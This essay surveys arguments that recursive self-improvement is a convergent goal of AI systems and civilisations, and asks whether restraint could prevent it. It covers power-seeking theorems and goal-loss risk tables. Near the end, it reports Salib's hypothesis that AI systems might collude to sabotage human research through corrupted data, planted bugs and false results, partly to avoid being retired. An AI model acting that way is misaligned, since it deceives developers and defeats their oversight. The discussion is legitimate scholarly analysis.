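# Recursive self-improvement as a convergent goal of technological civilisations, and whether coordinated restraint can prevent it

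## The claim and the terms it uses

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. According to one view, RSI is so useful for almost any purpose that every technological civilisation able to start it will do so.

If that view is right, a company or country that holds back can affect who achieves recursive self-improvement first, and perhaps when, but cannot prevent it. If the view is wrong, restraint could work, depending on ordinary matters such as treaties, inspections and trust. The claim covers any society able to build the necessary machines, human or otherwise. Humanity is the only known case, so most of the argument must rest on general reasoning about agents and rivals, with human history as a partial check.

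### Recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the term. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) reasoned that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, it could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

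Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that most later writers start from. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, but Gizmodo prints it. Good's summary of the paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not offering the argument as a reason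 to hold back.

The name "recursive self-improvement" came later. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a study of how to build a benevolent AI, defined a "seed AI" as one designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Yudkowsky with popularising the name and think it plausible that he coined it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, explained "recursive" as the requirement that a system get "better at getting better". On his account, a program that engineers a faster type of memory qualifies, but one that runs faster because it has more memory of the same kind does not, since it is no better at improving itself than before.

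The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread beyond the specialist literature in June 2026. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), it "erupted on social media" after Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the essay *When AI builds itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserved the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Two months later, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) used it "very inclusively" to cover situations where humans still do almost all of the work as well as those where they do none. In his sense, the AI may be editing its own files or building an entirely new system, and the gains may explode or quickly fizzle out.

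Whether RSI has already begun depends on which of these two definitions is used. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, while people kept a large advantage in choosing which problems to work on. In Ord's sense, this is RSI, so it has already begun. Favaro and Clark, looking at the same figures from their own company, wrote "We are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers use the term inconsistently. They point to a still looser sense, any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in human history.

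This report uses separate names for the two meanings. RSI means AI doing part or all of the work of building more capable AI, with each gain helping to produce the next. Full RSI means an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human work.

Neither definition requires a machine with a sense of self. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, uses "self" only in the structural sense that the process feeds back into itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say the loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, rather than one program rewriting its own code, as long as the improvements made in one cycle add to the capacity to make more.

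Neither definition involves speed, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish RSI from two other terms. A "self-sustaining acceleration" occurs when AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. An "intelligence explosion", in their strict sense, occurs when capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If new ideas became hard enough to find, a laboratory could automate all of its research without producing either. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes RSI as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as a process that the mechanism might drive, and the "singularity" as the hypothesised end state.

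### Convergent instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues for the sake of something else. In Yudkowsky's example, a person opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and goes to work to make money. Money is also a means to other things, and it is unusual in how many goals it serves. Someone who hopes to see Patagonia and someone who hopes to restore a church organ have almost nothing in common in their final aims, but both do well to start by saving.

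A convergent instrumental goal is something worth having as a means to almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals tend to pursue it. Yudkowsky contrasts Rockefeller's money with Gandhi's influence. Rockefeller could have spent the money he gave to philanthropy on anything. Gandhi could hardly have used his influence to wage a war, because it rested on his followers' respect for his peacefulness.

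Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, turns this into a rough test. The test is to take a very large set of goals, such as all those that a short computer program can specify and an agent could realistically plan for, and work out the best available plan for each. If at least 90% of the best plans fall into one class, such as "acquire more resources", that class is convergent. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and the test is a thought experiment, since nobody can carry out the search. The entry's proposed examples include acquiring computing power, optimising technology and improving one's own thinking, the last of which brings RSI into the discussion.

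Three of the entry's cautions affect what the claim about RSI can mean.

- Convergence is a default and allows exceptions. A person who has taken a vow of poverty does not refute the general usefulness of money.
- The strategy has to beat the alternatives, which is a higher bar than beating inaction. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco does get the passenger there, but it is a poor plan if another seller charges $400. RSI therefore has to be a better means than the other means on offer, slower and more closely supervised research among them.
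- No special craving is necessary. Airline passengers do not enjoy buying tickets. They buy them because they want to be somewhere else, and an agent could pursue RSI in just that spirit.

### Attractor states, and three strengths of the claim

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls down and eventually settles at the bottom, and it returns there after a nudge. The bottom is an attractor state, a condition that a system tends to move towards from many starting points and tends to stay in once there. The starting points that lead to it make up the attractor's basin, a term that *Recursive alignment with the principle of alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses in the same way. A marble on the table beside the bowl is outside the basin and stays where it is.

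Yampolskiy uses a stricter definition, in which an attractor is a region that the system cannot escape. His example is a program that makes other programs run faster. When someone applies it to its own source code, it gets perhaps 20% faster, then 3% faster on the next pass, and after a few more rounds it gains nothing. The attractor in this example is the point where improvement has run out. The attractor that people have in mind for civilisations is nearly the opposite, a state in which RSI is under way. Whether a society could later leave that state is a separate question from whether it enters it.

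The marble helps distinguish three claims that are often made together. The mildest is that civilisations have a *tendency* towards RSI, other things being equal, as a marble drifts on a slightly tilted table. A modest obstacle may be enough to stop them. A stronger claim is that RSI is an *attractor that effort can keep a system out of*, but only while the effort continues, as a hand must keep holding the marble against the side of the bowl. The strongest is *inevitability*, which means that every civilisation able to start RSI ends up doing so and no effort can prevent it.

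Anthropic described full recursive self-improvement (RSI) as "not inevitable". Someone can consistently accept that and still think there is a strong tendency towards it.

### Who might want it

Calling recursive self-improvement (RSI) a "goal of civilisations" uses the word "goal" loosely, because three quite different kinds of subject might be said to have that goal.

An AI system can have goals in a minimal sense if it chooses actions by their expected results. Such a system might come to treat improving itself as a step towards its goals. Whether it would depends on how it is designed and trained.

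A company or a state is made up of people and has budgets, leaders and some procedure for making decisions. It can pursue RSI using AI systems that have no aims of their own regarding their successors. It may also pursue RSI while preferring that everyone do so more slowly. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), which covered Anthropic's essay, noted that OpenAI had also published concerns about RSI. Both companies were building more capable models at the time. Anthropic added that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so as well.

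A civilisation has no leader and no decision procedure, so its "goal" is shorthand for the combined result of its members' actions. Rush-hour traffic jams form every weekday although no driver wants one, and a civilisation could likewise arrive at recursive self-improvement (RSI) with hardly anyone in favour. A single body with enough authority could also prevent RSI even if most people wanted it. Evidence about the goals of one kind of subject, such as a person, therefore does not apply to another, such as a civilisation, without further argument.

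### The argument in five premises

Different writers have supplied different parts of the case. Put together, they make an argument with five premises.

1. *Usefulness.* RSI is useful for almost any goal.
2. *Aggregation.* What is useful to the agents in a civilisation sets the direction of that civilisation.
3. *Rivalry.* Where several rivals can each carry out RSI, abstention by most of them does not stop it.
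4. *Self-reinforcement.* Once RSI has begun, it strengthens its own pull.
5. *Instability of restraint.* Agreements to abstain break down.

*Conclusion:* every technological civilisation able to start RSI will be drawn into it.

Premise 1 applies the idea of a convergent instrumental goal to AI systems, companies and states. Premise 2 extends the argument from these agents to the society they live in. The word "civilisation" can make this step easy to miss.

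Under the third premise, if ten laboratories can achieve recursive self-improvement and nine refuse, the tenth is enough to make it happen. This may also lead the nine to question what their refusal achieves. Anthropic, for example, worried that a slowdown might simply let "the least cautious actors" catch up.

Premise 4 has a technical reading and a social one, and either could be true without the other. On the technical reading, better AI makes AI research more productive, and under some conditions this gain outpaces the growing difficulty of further progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of self-amplifying RSI at the point where this happens, not at a particular level of intelligence. The social reading concerns competition between rivals. Ord expects RSI to widen the gap between a leader and a competitor a few months behind, making a winner-take-all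 contest more likely. Staying out would then put a rival at a greater disadvantage with each round.

A version of premise 5 appeared well before present AI systems. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy suggested global restrictions on dangerous future technologies, including AI. The Singularity Institute, which had published Yudkowsky's 2001 study, later answered that the benefits and competitive advantages of advanced AI would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce". Favaro and Clark gave a more specific reason in 2026, arguing that developers can hide training runs far more easily than states can hide missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. Premise 5 is sometimes stated as the claim that restraint is difficult to enforce, and sometimes as the much stronger claim that it is bound to fail.

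The three versions of the claim rely on these premises to different degrees. The tendency version requires only premise 1 and a loose form of premise 2, in which usefulness to agents is one of several influences on a society. It can be true even if agreements last or rivals all hold back.

The attractor version needs more assumptions. Rivalry makes the basin of attraction wide, because a single willing actor is enough to start the process, and self-reinforcement keeps the system there once it has entered. If the destination is full RSI, premise 4 is also needed to explain how humanity gets from partial to complete automation, since it has already started RSI in the inclusive sense. This version requires only the mild form of premise 5, that restraint can hold but takes continuing effort.

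Inevitability requires all five premises to hold without exception, although premise 4 could be dropped if the claim were only that RSI starts. "Almost any goal" is too weak, because someone with one of the remaining goals might have the power to stop everyone else. Agreements must always fail eventually, but the claim sets no date, so a ban that lasted three centuries before collapsing would be consistent with it. Premise 3 applies only where there are rivals. If a single government controls all of a civilisation's laboratories, a defender of inevitability has to show from premises 1 and 2 alone that the government would choose RSI.

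## Whether an AI with goals would try to improve itself

Premise 1, that RSI is useful for almost any goal, began as a claim about individual machines. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking AI systems of any design will have a "drive" to improve themselves, meaning a tendency they will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

### Omohundro's drive and Bostrom's limits

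Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. If it were powerful enough to change its own software, a better search algorithm would help it in every future game, while a good move would help it in only one. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro says that such a change gives the system better performance "forever", so the system will be strongly motivated to make it. The same reasoning applies to any system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal that lies partly in the future, whether it runs on a neural network or a theorem prover.

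He also expected self-improvement because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. Markets and natural selection remove such faults only where a competitor is already exploiting them. A machine that can inspect its own code could look for all of them and fix any that didn't take too many resources.

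Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves. He argued that if designers lock away a chess robot's machine code, the robot will treat the lock as another problem to solve. If they make it averse to editing itself, it could build a separate program to do the thinking it cannot do. The rest of his argument doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because a robot will work around a lock only if it can and if the extra wins are worth the effort.

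Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put "cognitive enhancement" on a list of goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue, alongside self-preservation, keeping their final goals, better technology and more resources. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make success more likely. But he thought the value of enhancement depended heavily on the agent's situation. An agent gains little from fixing inconsistent beliefs if it never meets anyone who would exploit them. If it can get reliable expert advice, it may have little use for intelligence of its own. Thinking also takes time, effort and storage, and some agents do better with less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a rock to attach to, then digests part of its own brain.

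He did expect an agent to value enhancing itself very highly in one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded, so that more is always better, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. An AI that runs a warehouse, as one of thousands of similar systems, meets neither condition.

### What the theorems prove

Both of these arguments were informal. Researchers have since proved results about related goals, mainly resources and power.

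*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its resources determine which actions it can take. It wants the highest total value across the final states of all the regions. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, and some plan there would return all the resources it uses plus extra, as solar panels generate more energy than it takes to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The proof is that the agent gains value elsewhere by taking them and loses none in the region it doesn't care about. A preference for leaving the region alone protects it only if that preference outweighs the gain.

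Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems are not mathematically difficult. They aimed to state the assumptions explicitly, and the main one is that the agent finds and follows the best possible plan.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how many goals make it best to keep options open. Their model has a finite number of states, and the agent chooses an action in each. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time. They define a state's power, roughly, as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets whatever reward is there. A state where it can either stay put or move to one other state and stay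 there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The main theorem relies on symmetry. Suppose the right-hand branch of a fork contains a copy of the left-hand one, plus an extra place to stop. If a reward function makes going left the best choice, swapping the rewards between the left-hand states and their copies makes going right at least as good. So for any reward function, at least half of the versions produced by shuffling its rewards among the states favour the branch with more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the share to at least three-quarters for avoiding the dead end in the same small world. It adds that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the best choice.

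These results count possible goals but do not show which ones developers will train into a system, and a minority of reward functions could include most of the ones people use. The results also concern optimal behaviour, which real systems only approximate. However, a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

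The theorems have a more basic gap when applied to RSI, because an optimal policy already picks the best action in every state, so an agent that follows one cannot get better at choosing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their framework can handle "intelligence enhancement" only crudely, for instance by letting the agent act once every hundred turns until it acquires the resources to act more often. The theorems therefore give some support to the idea that agents with many different goals would want open options and resources, including computing power. The step from there to self-improvement still depends on the informal arguments.

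### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that an agent is likely to pursue something from the claim that it would help the agent reach its goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects that inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He writes that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to upgrade itself first, since that would delay the milk. Omohundro's word "forever" matters a great deal here, because self-improvement uses time and resources up front, and an agent whose goal ends this afternoon may not have time to recoup them.

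Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that when there are two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. This counts slightly against cognitive enhancement, because an agent cannot know in advance which choices it will make once it is smarter. But he also finds biases towards preserving its desires and towards choices that allow more choices later.

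A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that none of his models includes an action that, like self-improvement, puts the agent in a better position for later. The commenter suggested an environment with a million time steps, a world described by a thousand numbers, and actions that give the agent more control over those numbers. Most randomly chosen goals would then favour gaining control early. Gallow replied that two biases would work against each other in such a case. The agent is more likely to start by gaining control because more plans begin that way, but less likely to because those plans are less predictable. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

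Part of the disagreement comes from what the random desires are about. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states of the world, while Gallow lets the agent care about anything, including how it reaches an outcome. An agent with random preferences about methods has no reason to prefer effective ones. Developers do not choose goals at random in either sense. They train systems on tasks where people mostly want the result, which seems closer to the commenter's account than to Gallow's, at least for long tasks.

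Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also separates these two claims, but on the grounds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. By the same reasoning, an AI might see that rewriting itself would help with its work and still leave its code alone, because it also values its developers' control over it.

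Thorstad tried a version of this on the language model GPT-4o. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. A single conversation about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what a system would do if it actually had the means, but it suggests that a model told to pursue one goal can still take other considerations into account.

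Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This is close to Bostrom's special case, and suggests that the incentive to self-improve is strongest for a few very capable systems and modest for the rest.

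### Salib's argument that an AI would decline

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that for most AI systems able to improve themselves, doing so would be too risky. People worry about building a machine smarter than themselves because it may not share their goals and they do not know how to ensure that it will (the "alignment" problem). Salib points out that an AI considering whether to build a better AI is in the same position. He adds that readers can take his references to an AI's "fears" and "reasons" as metaphor, provided the system acts as if it had them.

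Omohundro had already noticed that a change that subtly altered a robot's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He expected such systems to study themselves carefully and then go ahead with self-improvement, whereas Salib expects them to hold back.

An AI that makes paper clips and is trying to build a more capable successor might give it the same objective function, the formula that scored the original during training. If that formula credits each system only with the clips it makes itself, the successor would be a stronger competitor to the original. The original could avoid this by tying both systems to one shared score.

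Salib argues that this still fails because of *goal misgeneralisation*. Training can leave a system with a goal that was only correlated with a high score. The original might have learned to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. Its successor, trained on the same score, finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but the original cares about bending and would see this as a dangerous failure. The original also cannot copy its true goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that it cannot interpret.

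Salib cites experimental evidence that goals can go astray in this way. An AI learned to open chests with keys in a virtual environment where chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting all the keys, half of them useless, before opening the last chest. Salib thinks such misgeneralisation is probably the default for capable systems trained by reward. Thorstad regards the same behaviour as a quirk of a simple agent with narrow training, and expects such errors to become rarer as training broadens. If he is right, an AI has less to fear from its successor, and Salib's argument is much weaker. Someone who doubts that misaligned AI is a serious danger therefore can't rely much on this argument to expect AI to hold back.

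Salib's forecast depends on which of six possible orders an AI gains three abilities in: seeing the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor. If alignment came before self-improvement, an AI could improve itself to the limit as soon as it was able to. He thinks this unlikely, since most people can follow the argument about risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects an AI to understand the danger before it can improve itself, and to wait. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems get their way. On his account this is only a pause, because an AI that solved alignment would have no further reason to avoid improving itself.

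The argument assumes that a rational agent preserves its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. That may be correct about the moment of abandonment, but the agent decides whether to upgrade before then, while it still has the goal. If it compares possible futures by how well they serve that goal, it will count a future in which nobody pursues the goal as a loss, whether or not rationality requires it to.

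### How much risk of goal loss is worth taking

The risk of losing its goals should stop an agent from improving itself only if that risk outweighs the benefit. Suppose an agent has a 0.4 probability of reaching its goal as it is now. Improving itself would raise this to 0.9 if its goals survive, but lower it to 0 if they do not, because the new system would work towards something else. If the chance of goal loss is *d*, improving gives the agent a probability of 0.9 × (1 − *d*), which is better than 0.4 as long as *d* is below 1 − 0.4/0.9, or about 56%.

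In general, the highest acceptable risk equals one minus the ratio of the agent's chance without the change to its chance with it. The table applies this rule to this case and four others.

| Situation | Chance without the change | Chance with it, if goals survive | Highest acceptable risk of goal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 0.9 | about 56% |
| The agent is already doing well | 0.8 | 0.9 | about 11% |
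| A rival's progress has cut its present chance | 0.1 | 0.9 | about 89% |
| A second round, after the first succeeds | 0.9 | 1.0 at most | 10% |
| A safe upgrade to 0.6 is also available | 0.6 | 0.9 | about 33% |

Salib's conclusion holds for an agent that is already doing well but not for one that is losing to a rival, even if both have the same goal and run the same risk of losing it. Whether an AI system would want to improve itself depends most on how well it expects to do without improving.

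Recursive improvement takes more than one round. An agent that would accept nearly even odds of losing its goals in the first round should refuse a 15% risk in the second, because it has so little left to gain. Even a 5% risk in each round adds up to about a 40% chance of goal loss over ten rounds.

All this assumes a goal that the agent either reaches or does not. An extreme alternative is an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and values each digit equally. If every round of improvement multiplies its output by ten, it should accept any risk of goal loss below 90%, round after round. At a risk of 80% per round, its goals have about a 0.03% chance of surviving five rounds, yet its expected output is still 32 times its starting output. Whether an agent would keep improving itself therefore depends heavily on Bostrom's condition that its goals be "fairly unbounded",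 since agents with modest goals have reason to stop early.

The zero for lost goals is also a simplification, because a successor whose goals have drifted a little may still do some of what the original wanted. If the drifted successor in the starting case had a 0.2 chance of reaching the original goal, the acceptable risk would rise from 56% to about 71%. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The calculation here treats promoting a goal as raising either the probability of reaching it or the expected amount achieved, and other accounts might give different limits.

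### Ways to improve without losing the goal

Some goals may be easier to preserve than others. Bostrom remarks that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. A short, explicit goal should also be easier to copy into a successor and check afterwards. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to write their goals out clearly for this reason. But today's leading systems get their goals from training, and nobody has a short formula for what they have learned. Simplicity would help an AI that had been programmed with an explicit goal or had learned to read its own parameters, but Salib's objection still applies to the others.

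Faster hardware avoids much of the difficulty because it doesn't require new goals. When Salib posted a shorter version of his paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, one commenter said that if they were a mind running on silicon, they would be comfortable with better processors and more memory but warier of changes to their core algorithms. Others suggested that an AI could improve its models of the world, build narrow tools, or make temporary copies of itself and delete them after a task. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but he thought they were also less likely to transform a system's abilities. He cited Bostrom's view that even a very large increase in speed could change how a mind behaves.

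As the same commenter noted, an AI that had become more capable through safe upgrades might then be able to prove that deeper changes were safe. Until then, having safe upgrades available makes risky ones less attractive. In the last row of the table, an upgrade to 0.6 with no risk to the goals lowers the acceptable risk of the more drastic change from 56% to 33%. An AI with good safe options would probably start with those, and could improve a great deal before it faced Salib's problem.

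Another reader proposed that an AI could improve itself in small steps, with checks after each one and a backup to restore if something went wrong. Salib answered that a successor whose goals had changed would not want to restore the backup. The backup helps only if something other than the altered system decides whether to use it.

### Cooperation as the attractor

Waser (2008) accepted that some goals are convergent but drew a more hopeful conclusion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that he held that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. If so, an AI that depended on others would have a reason to avoid alarming them. Rewriting its own mind might well alarm them, since nobody could be sure that the new version would keep the old one's promises. Bostrom similarly says that an agent might adopt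 honouring its commitments as a final goal, so that others can trust it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that in their model an agent trades only when it gains more from trade than it would from force. They say Waser's view holds as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Beyond that point, the machine would need some other reason to treat people well, such as caring about them.

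This reply creates a difficulty for Waser when applied to self-improvement, because greater capability would free an AI from needing partners. An AI that could improve quickly and unnoticed would have a reason to do so even if its partners objected, but one that had to improve slowly and in full view would risk losing their help while it still needed it. Cooperation therefore discourages self-improvement mainly while others can see what the AI is doing and still have something it needs.

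### Developers may do the improving anyway

Much of this debate concerns what an AI would choose, but people can improve AI systems regardless of what the systems would prefer, as Salib concedes. He also warns about narrow tools that help people improve AI but have no model of their own goals, and so could not recognise a risk to those goals.

Events since Salib wrote fit this concession better than the plateau he predicted. In 2024 he observed that GPT-4 did not yet seem very good at machine-learning research. Two years later, RSI in the inclusive sense was under way at Anthropic because the company wanted it. Salib's forecast was about what would happen if AI systems had a say, so this does not refute it.

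He suggests that AI systems able to improve themselves could agree not to, and might find this easier than people do because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. They could then obstruct human researchers by corrupting data, planting bugs or producing false results that lead to dead ends. They would have a motive besides fear of a misaligned successor, since developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

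This would protect people only if the systems were capable enough to deceive their developers and kept deceiving them at every laboratory doing the work. Developers who noticed a model doing poor research could also retrain it or give the work to another model.

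## From single agents to whole civilisations

Premise 2 is that a civilisation develops in whatever direction is useful to the agents in it. But an AI system, a company and a government might each have good reason to pursue RSI, and it would not follow that their society will develop it.

### The Intelligence Principle

A bold attempt to make this step comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) proposed the Intelligence Principle, which holds that cultures evolve mainly through efforts to preserve and increase their knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Dick meant this to cover any society and any method, including biotechnology, genetic engineering and AI. A society with the opportunity to improve its intelligence would take it,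 or "fail to do so at its own peril".

Dick argued from three premises that SETI should expect most of the minds it finds to be machines. Most searchers had imagined beings like humans, only older and wiser.

- *Age.* Sun-like stars had formed by about a billion years after the Big Bang. If intelligence then took another five billion years to evolve, the first could have appeared somewhere about 7.5 billion years ago. For our own galaxy, where the oldest stars formed later, Dick's estimate is four or five billion years ago.
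- *Lifetime.* Technological civilisations last more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
- *Cultural evolution.* Culture changes far faster than biology and eventually overtakes it, so an old civilisation has had time to build minds better than the ones it evolved with.

He thought the change to artificial minds would almost certainly be complete within about a thousand years of the first computers. If civilisations last a billion years and are biological for only the first thousand, one in a million is biological at any given time.

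That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed lifetime. If civilisations typically last 10,000 years, one in ten would be biological, and if they last less than a thousand, most might be. The age premise establishes how much time was available, which doesn't show how long any civilisation survived. As Dick acknowledges, the only data point for lifetime is humanity, which shows that a civilisation can last at least a century after inventing radio.

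The premise about culture is weaker still. Dick says that no theory of cultural evolution is widely accepted, even for Earth, so he extrapolates from current trends. He also considers whether moral objections might stop a society from replacing itself with machines, and answers that they may lose their force over the longer term "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". This argument is circular because it assumes the principle it is meant to defend.

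Dick also concedes, with the phrase "at its own peril", that a society can decline to improve its intelligence but will suffer for it. His main example is the other hominid species, which *Homo sapiens* outcompeted. A society without competitors would not face that danger.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, made a more careful claim. His technological completion conjecture holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions can speed up one capability and leave another neglected. But general progress in instruments and understanding should eventually make the neglected one achievable with very little effort, or somebody will reach it by an indirect route.

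Bostrom explained how the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would ever achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while other research continued. Someone could accept the conjecture but still expect research as a whole to stop before it was complete.

The proviso that development continues therefore leaves room only for drastic restraint, in which a society ceases its development efforts. A society that banned RSI but carried on with medicine and physics would still be developing, so the conjecture implies that it would eventually get the capability anyway. A ban on RSI alone that lasted for ever would be a counterexample to the conjecture. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, calls a similar proviso in Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis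 "intrinsically ambiguous" and would prefer societies to steer development itself.

Like the claim of inevitability, the conjecture sets no date, so it is consistent with a very long ban. Bostrom also says that having a capability does not mean using it, so a civilisation might learn how to build an AI that designs its own successor and never run one. And the conjecture is about what people become able to do, by whatever means. If slower human research eventually produced the medicines that a self-improving AI would have found, the conjecture would be satisfied for medicine.

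Bostrom doubted that humanity would choose to stop. He wrote that technology would level off permanently by choice only if enough people became unwilling to keep developing it. Their decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement, and hold for tens of thousands of years. Whatever achieved this, such as worldwide surveillance or mind control, would also have to leave the human condition basically unchanged.

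The last of these difficulties matters less for RSI. Bostrom was asking whether human life could stay roughly the same, whereas a ban on RSI enforced by total surveillance would still be a ban, however unpleasant. Restraint has to be permanent only if the aim is to show that RSI is not inevitable. A government that wants to delay RSI by fifty years has to solve the problems of willingness and reach, but not permanence.

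### Futures that almost nobody chose

Neither the principle nor the conjecture explains in much detail how the interests of many agents combine into one direction. Guive Assadi offers a mechanism in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result must differ in a significant and lasting way from what the dominant actors would have picked beforehand, had they been able to, but it doesn't have to be bad. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count, and neither does competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election.

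Assadi's historical example is agriculture. Farming gets more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake because nobody chose it.

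Agriculture is good evidence that a whole species can be drawn into a technology, but poor evidence for premise 2. Farming spread because groups that farmed displaced groups that did not, which is the rivalry described in premise 3. This would have happened whether or not farming improved the average farmer's life.

RSI does not have to arrive this way. If most of the people in charge want it, its arrival is a choice, and Assadi's term does not apply. His account matters most when they would rather not have it.

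Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want.
- Strong coordination among many actors could do the same without a government over them.
- A strong advantage for defence over attack would let a group ignore its competitors. The Andaman islanders kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farming peoples could not reach them by sea.

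Assadi then derives a minimum probability of an evolutionary future. If competition always produces such a future when all three conditions are missing, this minimum is the chance of no world government, times the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, times the chance of no strong defensive advantage given the absence of both. If each condition has an even chance of appearing when the earlier ones have not, the minimum is 12.5%. Each would need a chance of about 78% or more to bring the minimum below 1%. These numbers are illustrations, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. He says the total should be lower if humanity might first go extinct or lose control to AI.

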